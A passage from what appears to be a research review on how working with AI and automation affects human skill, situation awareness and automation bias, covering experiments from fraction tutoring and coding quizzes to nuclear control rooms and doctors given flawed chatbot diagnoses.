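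After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. The 189 who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%, while the 82 who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%. This does not show that asking for answers caused the worse results, because people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted hints may have been more interested in the problems to begin with. The two groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, which suggests they were similar but does not establish it. Another 37 people said they had not used the chatbot, and they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group, which also worked without its help. These 37 people were probably better at fractions or more motivated in some way that the easy problems did not reveal, and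 the same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

### Why a short session cannot show skill decay

The sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, too short for adults to lose a skill they had presumably learned at school. The control group had just done eleven or twelve fraction problems by hand and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers. The control group could therefore do better on the test because it had warmed up, even if the AI group was as good as when it started.

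Liu and colleagues report that people who asked for answers scored 0.11 lower on the test than on the easy problems, while the control group's score hardly changed. But two of the three test problems had more steps than any of the easy ones, so the lower score doesn't show that anyone had got worse at fractions.

The researchers suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. An AI that finishes a problem in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary work feels slow. People who rely on AI may also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone. The experiments did not test either reason, and annoyance at losing the chatbot could also explain the results. The test came immediately afterwards, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts until the next day.

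The pay also limits what the experiments can show about emergencies. The researchers told participants that they would receive a flat fee however many problems they got right. This makes skipping a cleaner measure of willingness to work, but people who skipped lost no money. A nurse whose dosing software has failed has a strong reason to keep trying, so she might not show the extra skipping. But if she had never practised the calculation, motivation would not make up for that. She would also be working under time pressure and fear, which the experiments did not include, so the overall effect on her could be larger or smaller than on the participants.

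### Puzzles with a price on help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 people for solving logic puzzles and charged them for help. In each puzzle, participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then worked alone again. One condition had no AI. In the other two, participants could ask for help as often as they liked from a simulated AI that never made a mistake, and each request revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one AI condition and 0.18 in the other.

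The researchers varied the price of help to change how often people asked for it. Participants asked 6.67 times on average when help was cheap and 3.33 times when it was expensive, but even this difference passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). Between the first phase and the last, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order would be expected if help took the place of practice, but the difference between no help and cheap help again passed only the lenient test.

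In the last phase, the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had received none. Twenty seconds matters little in a puzzle, but someone facing a deadline in an emergency can fail by responding too slowly, even if their decision is correct.

Wu and colleagues also used people's performance in the middle phase to predict how fast they would work alone at the end. For people who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by 0.22 objects per minute, or about 6 percent of their actual speed. For everyone else, it was too low by 0.15. The overestimate came from a statistical model and is not evidence that participants overrated themselves. Because a single model covered everyone, its errors had to balance out, so the result shows only that people who had asked for help later worked more slowly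 alone than others with the same middle-phase score.

A further analysis estimated how much each person's ability had changed, using accuracy and speed before and after:

change in ability = constant + *b*₁ × starting ability + *b*₂ × share of time spent working alone

The last term is the time spent on each puzzle before the first request for help. The estimate of *b*₂ was positive but barely distinguishable from zero (0.125, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246). When the researchers replaced this time with the number of requests, they found no association. How long people think before asking may matter more than how often they ask. But participants chose how long to think, and people who learn faster may also be more willing to keep thinking.

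### School mathematics with a chatbot or a tutor

Adults who do fractions for a researcher have little reason to care whether they learn anything. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, studied students who were learning material from their own curriculum and whose scores counted towards their grades. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

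Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising:

- The control classes had only their books and notes.
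- Some classes also had a plain chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had a short instruction to help with the problem.
- Others had a tutoring version. Its instructions contained the correct solution and common mistakes, and told it to give hints without giving away the answer.

The control classes scored 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. The plain chatbot added 14 points to that score, and the tutoring version added 36. On the exam, the control classes scored 32. The classes that had used the plain chatbot scored about 5 points lower, and those that had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the control classes. The often-quoted 17 percent drop from this study is the 5-point gap as a share of the control classes' exam score.

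When the researchers sent the plain chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. If students had learned from its faulty reasoning on a practice problem, they should have done worse on the matching exam problem, but the researchers found no sign of this. They conclude that students mostly copied answers without working through them. If so, a more accurate model would have raised practice scores further without improving exam scores much.

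Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. Those with the tutoring version believed they had done better on the exam, although they scored no higher than the control classes. People who do not realise they have failed to learn something have no reason to practise it.

The exams counted towards grades, so low effort is a less likely explanation here than in the fraction experiments. These students seem to have gained less skill from the session than the others did. They took each exam immediately after practising, so the study cannot show whether the gap lasted until the end of term.

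People can still learn when a chatbot helps them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group without help, though the learning gains of the two hint groups did not differ significantly.

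### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

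The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives 17 percent. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without in its summary. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. But everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

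The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it's a serious problem for anyone who may have to take over from an AI, because a person taking over broken code first has to work out what is wrong with it.

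The researchers used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they worked. Twelve people, in three of the groups, left most of the coding or debugging to the chatbot, and those groups' average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent. The other twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their groups' averages ranged from 65 to 86 percent, about the same as or higher than the average for developers without AI. Each group had only two to seven members, and people chose their own way of working, so we can't conclude that the way they worked caused the difference in scores.

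Getting people to work without AI was difficult. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 percent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after a clearer warning. They then switched recruitment platforms and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also asked their participants not to use other tools, but some may have done so anyway, which could have made the measured gaps larger or smaller.

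### People who have only ever worked with AI

Learning a profession takes years, so learning less in one short session may not matter. A trainee who copies an answer today may learn the same thing from a colleague next week. But the gaps could also build up if each one makes the next topic harder to follow.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises several longer-term studies. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A wider spread could be dangerous in an emergency even if the average stays the same, because the average matters less than the ability of whoever is on duty.

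Using AI can also make people better at working without it. Yao reports that during outages of a call centre's AI assistant, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they did before they got it.

Yao's own study covers the longest period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI and inferred it from how people practised: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick corrections. Among users who had not reached two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among those who had reached the contests, the link was weaker and not statistically significant.

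At one of those contests, teams whose members had moved further towards the pattern tended to do somewhat better, at least among people who had started in the AI era. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI favour people who use it to support their practice over those who use it to avoid practising. This is plausible, but the pattern is a doubtful measure of AI use. Someone who solves problems on the first attempt may be skilled or choose easy problems. The shift towards the pattern also did not clearly coincide with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

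Beginners can also lose practice without choosing to. Yao cites research by Beane on robotic surgery, in which an expert controls the operation from a console. Trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found their own ways to learn. A junior programmer could end up in the same position if a senior colleague and an AI agent do the work that beginners used to do.

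If everyone entering a profession has used AI since the first day of training, they may lack skills that their older colleagues learned without it. A refresher course may be enough for older colleagues whose skills have faded, but the newcomers may need to learn those skills for the first time. Their employer may not notice the gap because their assisted work looks good, and the Turkish students' experience suggests that the newcomers may not notice it either. If the programming results apply more widely, the newcomers would be weakest at finding out why something has gone wrong. These are projections from short experiments, and newcomers who use AI mainly for explanations might end up knowing more than their predecessors did.

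No study appears to have randomly assigned beginners to learn with or without AI, followed them for years and then tested them alone on an unfamiliar problem. AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on it. A keyword search can miss papers, and some research on deskilling is published outside these conferences, as the colonoscopy and school studies were. A long study will get harder to run as AI spreads, because once every beginner in a profession trains with AI, researchers will have no similar group training without it from which to estimate *u*.

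## Losing track of a situation that a machine is handling

Bainbridge pointed out that people who have kept all their skill can still struggle when they take over from a machine, because they don't know what has been happening. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) recounts the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. Holding altitude is basic work for an airline crew, so skill decay is an unlikely explanation.

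The crew lacked situation awareness, which has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot might see the altitude reading fall, realise that the autopilot has stopped holding altitude, and work out that the plane will hit the ground in a few minutes. Each level depends on the one before, so a crew who miss the falling reading cannot reach the other two. Gouraud and colleagues define the out-of-the-loop problem as the loss of one or more of these levels.

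Unlike skill decay, losing track of the situation can happen on a pilot's first day with an autopilot, and it ends once he has flown by hand long enough to catch up. An ordinary skill test won't detect it, because a pilot who flies the test by hand from the start knows what the aircraft is doing.

### How people fall out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris ran an early experiment on the problem, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules to reach a decision, and then the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information, though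 falling vigilance and poorer feedback from the system were also possible causes.

Someone who chooses a route has to look up the alternatives, compare them and commit to one, while someone watching a machine choose only has to check that the result looks normal. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA (Wickens, 2021), links this to the generation effect, people's tendency to remember what they produced themselves better than what they only saw. An operator who has just opened a valve knows it is open, but one who watched an automatic system open it may not.

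In several studies cited by Gouraud and colleagues, operators also looked at the raw information less often when automation was running than when they did the work by hand. Some of this is sensible, since saving attention is one reason to automate a task, and it becomes complacency only if the machine makes enough errors to justify checking it more often. But when the machine stops, a person who looked away for good reasons knows as little about the situation as one who was complacent. Experience doesn't prevent this. In a study by Endsley and Rodgers, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other.

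The attention that people save may go to something unrelated. The 747 pilots' thoughts strayed most with the autopilot on. In another simulator study, by Casner and Schooler, pilots with nothing to do thought about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. Gouraud and colleagues describe a model in which mind wandering reinforces itself. Someone whose attention drifts takes in less and understands the situation less well, so the displays mean less to him and are less able to hold his attention. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether complacency causes mind wandering or results from it.

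When the machine stops, operators have to understand the situation again before they can use their skill. They must notice the failure, read several displays and work out what the machine had been doing, and only then decide what to do. The process keeps changing in the meantime, so an operator who needs a minute to understand the situation may act on information that is a minute out of date.

### The lumberjack effect

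If passivity is the cause, people should be less able to cope with a failure when the automation has been doing more of the work. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. As the degree of automation rises, the person and machine together do better in routine conditions (*a* goes up), but the person does worse after a failure (*d* goes down), which is what matters in an emergency.

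The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a combined analysis of earlier results, by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rank orders. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by people's results, and then calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

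τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares systems A, B and C, from least to most automated. If people recovered best with A and worst with C, recovery was worse with the more automated system in all three pairs, so τ = −1. If they recovered best with B, then A, then C, recovery was worse with the more automated system in two pairs and better in one, so τ = −0.33. The researchers counted two systems as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant, and they averaged τ across experiments.

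| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The routine benefit is clear. The harm after a breakdown is less consistent, though five of the nine experiments found it and the average was significant (p = 0.03). The result for awareness was barely significant and the result for workload just missed significance, both on one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach. Rank orders also don't measure the size of the harm, so a half-second delay counts the same as a half-minute delay if both are significant. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

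The harm appeared to rise sharply between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In six experiments that compared systems across this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions when a return to manual control is a serious concern. The boundary makes psychological sense, because an operator who no longer chooses actions also loses the generation effect. But the −0.90 average rests on very little evidence, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and one of her co-authors had worked on both experiments.

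Wickens describes another experiment, in which people steered a simulated robotic arm by hand without help, steered it with an on-screen line that showed how far they were off course, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six flawless trials, the system received wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The autopilot had given the best routine performance, but the people supervising it did worst after the failure. The line alone also improved routine performance, and performance fell little when the line was wrong. This fits the claim, although the autopilot kept running after it went wrong, so people had to notice the error before they could take over.

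The role of situation awareness is less certain. Wickens concedes that the effect on awareness in the meta-analysis was weak and that a correlation does not establish a cause. He has better evidence from an experiment with 48 people who had worked with air traffic control before. They used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and half of them also had a display of the aircraft's heights. After a long run of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have caused a second conflict. People with the height display dealt with this first failure much better and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. However, the display may have helped simply by showing them the second conflict, even if they had not been following the traffic any better beforehand.

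### A test in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results from students doing simple tasks would hold for professionals running complex plants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they report an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure guide at one of three degrees of automation. In every scenario, a valve that should have closed stayed open.

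Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant differences in how well the crews handled the fault, or in their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, raised five objections to the study. The most important is that the valve malfunctioned but the procedure guide kept working, so the crews never had to do without it. In effect, the study measured *a* during a plant fault, while the lumberjack effect is about *d*. A more capable guide would be expected to help people deal with a stuck valve. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an AI stops working, but it is relevant to emergencies in which the AI keeps working.

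They also object that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in how well people handled the fault. This is fair, because a non-significant result from eight crews can't rule out a sizeable harm. But the small sample doesn't explain the rise in awareness, which did show up with the same eight crews. Wickens and colleagues criticise how that awareness was measured, which was by having the crews rate how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what he needs to know in a takeover.

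The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not changed, and Wickens and colleagues think they should have given it more. These reports are hard to interpret because experienced operators have probably heard the usual worries about automation and may repeat them. The remaining objection is that the study did not measure routine performance. This rules out a test of the whole trade-off but doesn't affect the test of the part about failures.

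In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accused their critics of misrepresenting them on one point, responded to each objection and kept their conclusion, still warning designers that evidence for the effect in complex workplaces was lacking. In a separate response to Kaber, another automation researcher, they gave a more general reason for doubt. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so nobody should expect to deduce from experimental data how people will perform in them. If that is right, we couldn't infer much about cockpits or hospitals from a result in one nuclear simulator either.

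One side had shown a trade-off in laboratory experiments, mostly with students, while the other had shown that professionals with a working guide did not handle plant faults measurably worse when the guide did more. Neither side had tested how professionals in a realistic control room perform when the guide is taken away, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

### The argument over what counts as a failure

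In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and they use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. In many experiments, the automation suddenly stops for no apparent reason, but in real accidents it may work as intended in conditions its designers had not planned for, or enter a mode that the crew don't know about. Published experiments on automated driving have rarely covered the first of these two situations.

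Endsley partly agreed in a reply published the same year, but she rejected the first objection by Wickens and colleagues because she accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures. Her reply seems to leave part of the dispute unsettled, because a stuck valve with a working guide is a different test from a guide that has stopped, whatever people call the two events.

Endsley endorsed the other four objections and added some of her own. After the first scenario with an open valve, the crews could expect another, so the later faults can't have surprised them much. The crews also had no competing task. Endsley argues that automation can raise awareness by freeing attention, and that this benefit disappears once people have something else to do. Her 1999 experiment with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, fits this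 argument: 30 people did a single task, and their awareness rose with automation. But Endsley and Kiris had found a loss of awareness in a single task, and the meta-analysis found no sign that the number of tasks made a difference.

Endsley also cites a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, 58 percent of which involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This is good evidence that the problem happens to professionals in complex settings, but it doesn't establish that the problem gets worse as the degree of automation rises, because the list leaves out flights on which automation prevented trouble or the crew took over without difficulty. She is also inconsistent about the other studies that critics have cited against the effect. She discounts two of them as too small (one had six participants, and the other had three in each condition)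 but counts their non-significant trends as support.

Other researchers moved the argument away from the definition. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thinks the main question is whether the display lets a flight crew understand what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and an accident still follows. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes studying how systems of several people and machines respond to failures. Skraaning and Jamieson report that none of the fifteen commentaries they received argued that the failures experimenters usually stage are representative of real work. That affects both sides of the original dispute, since the laboratory results depend on such failures.

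### Faster recovery with less automation

A larger experiment has since tested whether people recover more slowly from a higher degree of automation. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three 30-minute sessions. All the students first learned to find and resolve conflicts by hand. Half then worked with an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, but these students still had to judge whether the two would come too close and, if so, act. The other half had an aid that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both aids handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

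The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, but students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the 5-mile minimum separation.

Users of the highlighting aid also intervened more often when two aircraft would have passed safely. People who are quick to intervene will respond faster to real conflicts, but they will also act more often when there is no conflict. Part of the 12 seconds may therefore reflect a greater readiness to act rather than a better grasp of the traffic. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not tell how much each contributed. The experiment supports the prediction of harm but does not establish its cause.

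An aid that misses one conflict in five also gives people a reason to stay alert, which a better aid might not. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on making automated systems understandable, describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable. If so, the delay could be longer with a system that fails once a year, but an afternoon-long experiment can't test that.

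### Detecting that someone has drifted off

If people lose track gradually, software might detect it and give them back some of the work before anything fails. Griffiths and colleagues tried the simplest way to detect it, asking students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the aid on ten-point scales. When a student's workload rating was one point above his own average, his odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. The factor for fatigue was 1.40. These results fit poorly with the idea that people fail at takeovers mainly because they have too little to do.

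The link between ratings and performance also changed from one study to the next. Students using the more automated aid resolved more missed conflicts when they trusted it more than usual, but an earlier study by Griffiths's team had linked rising trust in the same aid to slower recovery. The earlier finding on fatigue did not replicate either. A system that used these ratings to adjust its automation could easily adjust it the wrong way.

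Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, looked for signs of disengagement and falling vigilance in people's eyes. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes and judged whether an autopilot's changes followed a rule. They waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each change and responded more slowly after longer waits. Their eyes explored the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but other measures, such as blinks and eyelid opening, distinguished disengagement from falling vigilance. Eye measurements predicted response speed better than chance.

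The result is promising, but it comes from very few people, none of whom had to take over from the autopilot. The slower responses may also have another cause. The rule required participants to compare each change with the previous one, so a longer wait also gave them more time to forget the previous one. The researchers left out the roughly 10 percent of trials in which people gave no response, and those may have included the worst lapses.

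### When the machine delivers a finished analysis

Most of this research is about people supervising something that changes from second to second. Someone who asks a language model whether a supplier is likely to go bankrupt gets a document that stays the same while she looks away and that she can reread tomorrow. The findings on vigilance and on slow responses after a long wait hardly apply to her.

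The shift from active to passive work probably does carry over. If she had done the analysis herself, she would have gone through the accounts, considered a few explanations for a bad quarter and rejected some of them, and she would know which figure the conclusion depended on. A reader of the finished version may remember little besides the conclusion. If the supplier then loses its largest customer while the AI is unavailable, she has to reconstruct the reasoning before she can revise it. This only delays her if she has a week, but if she has an hour, she is in much the same position as an operator who has just taken over a plant.

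Perhaps she would be safer if the AI only laid out the evidence and she chose what to do. The meta-analysis included experiments with aids that advise people on decisions, so the boundary between analysing and choosing may matter outside process control. But few experiments support the claimed jump in harm, so this is only a reasonable guess. Language models also often give the evidence and a recommendation in the same answer, and she can't easily ignore a recommendation she has already read.

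An AI's analysis often describes a situation that is still changing. Suppose an engineer in charge of a large outage follows it by reading an AI's summary of the error logs every ten minutes. If the summaries stop, she has to go back to raw logs that she hasn't looked at for hours. The same thing can happen over months. An engineer who approves an AI's changes to a program every day may still be able to write code but not know how the program's parts now work together. When the program breaks, she has to learn that before she can fix it.

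## Failing to notice that the machine is wrong

An engineer whose AI has stopped working knows she has to go back to the raw logs. But if the AI is still running and leaves the one important error out of its summary, nothing prompts her to check the logs, and she bases her decisions on misleading information.

Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission, as when a doctor overlooks a growth that the detection software did not mark. Following a machine's bad advice is an error of commission, as when the doctor removes harmless tissue because the software marked it.

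Complacency tends to lead to omissions, because someone who checks too little sees only what the machine flags. Automation bias can lead to omissions or wrong actions, since a person may trust the absence of an alert, or the machine's advice, over other evidence. For example, a complacent engineer doesn't open the log, while an engineer with automation bias opens it, sees an error that doesn't fit the machine's summary, and believes the summary anyway. An observer would find the two hard to tell apart, and the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats them as overlapping problems in which attention is central.

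### How much checking is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, so checking less is not always a mistake. A check is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the cost of missing it, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100 changes to a program. The programmer would catch 80 percent of these mistakes by reading the changes carefully, and each one she misses takes ten hours to repair. Reading a change then saves her 0.01 × 0.8 × 600 = 4.8 minutes on average. If it takes five minutes, she can reasonably skip it. If the AI made a mistake in 1 of every 50 changes, reading would save 9.6 minutes and she ought to do it.

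People have good reason to check a machine less as it improves. Even someone who checks as much as she should will miss some errors, so a missed error alone does not prove complacency.

People rarely know *p*. They learn it partly by checking, so a programmer who stops reading the AI's changes also stops finding its mistakes, and the AI looks more reliable to her than it is. This can produce the "automation conundrum" that *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes. She also formed her checking habits on routine days. During an unusual outage, the AI may be wrong more often and its mistakes may do more harm, so she should check much more than usual.

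Fading skill makes this worse by lowering *q*. If the programmer's chance of spotting a mistake falls from 80 to 30 percent, reading the changes helps her less, so she has less reason to read them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, which may be sensible if the errors had little effect on them. But people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer errors, even though their attitude could not have made the suggestions more accurate.

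### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice failures in a machine that usually works. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the software's failures than those with changing reliability.

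*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in more detail, with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, of which the software caught 14 at high reliability and 9 at low reliability. Participants had ten seconds to respond to each one it missed. Detection rose above 80 percent after the fourth block in the group with varying reliability but stayed low in the group with constant reliability. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

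In this research, predictability seems to have mattered more than reliability. Among people whose software had constant reliability, those whose software missed seven malfunctions per block did not differ significantly from those whose software missed two, although these subgroups were small. People often cite the research more broadly, as evidence that reliable machines make people complacent. A machine that is right 99 percent of the time is also well outside the range tested in the 1992 report. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest that complacency could matter for such machines too.

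The participants may also have had good reason to ignore the gauges, since the instructions told them to focus on steering and fuel, and a missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds. But the group with varying reliability had the same instructions and caught far more failures, apparently without doing worse at the other tasks. The constant group therefore seems to have gained nothing by checking the gauges less, which is good evidence of complacency in the strict sense.

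People in the 1993 study detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. They missed failures when other work took their attention, and someone handling an emergency usually has plenty of other work.

### Doctors with flawed advice

Monitoring tasks mostly test errors of omission. More of the research on language models concerns errors of commission, because the models give advice. An early example is a 2023 experiment by Harvard Business School researchers with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the consultants with GPT-4 worked 25.1 percent faster on product-development tasks, but were 19 percent less likely to reach the correct answer on a business problem outside the model's strengths. Newer models might well solve that problem, but they still make mistakes on others,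 and researchers have since planted mistakes to see how professionals respond.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors could consult the recommendations or ignore them. Three doctors scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which version each had received.

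Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, but only three of the second group's recommendations were flawed. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

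But the trial does not establish that errors misled the doctors to that extent. A doctor who recognised and ignored all three errors would still have had to diagnose those cases alone, while the other group had sound help with all six, so she would probably have scored lower anyway. The trial had no group working without AI, which would be needed to separate the effect of losing sound help from the effect of being misled. All the doctors had taken the AI course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped.

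Other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

A similar trial tested whether warnings help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two warnings separately. If most of the improvement came from the traffic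 light, doctors were partly relying on other models to catch ChatGPT's mistakes, which fails when all the models make the same mistake.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Planted errors let researchers control what goes wrong, but a real model's mistakes may look different, and having half of the recommendations wrong is far from normal use. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own mistakes instead. The researchers built a system that searches medical texts and answers questions with links to its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. After answering each question, they saw the system's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

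Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Out of 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Whether the doctors switched depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported the answer:

| Situation | A source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
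| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

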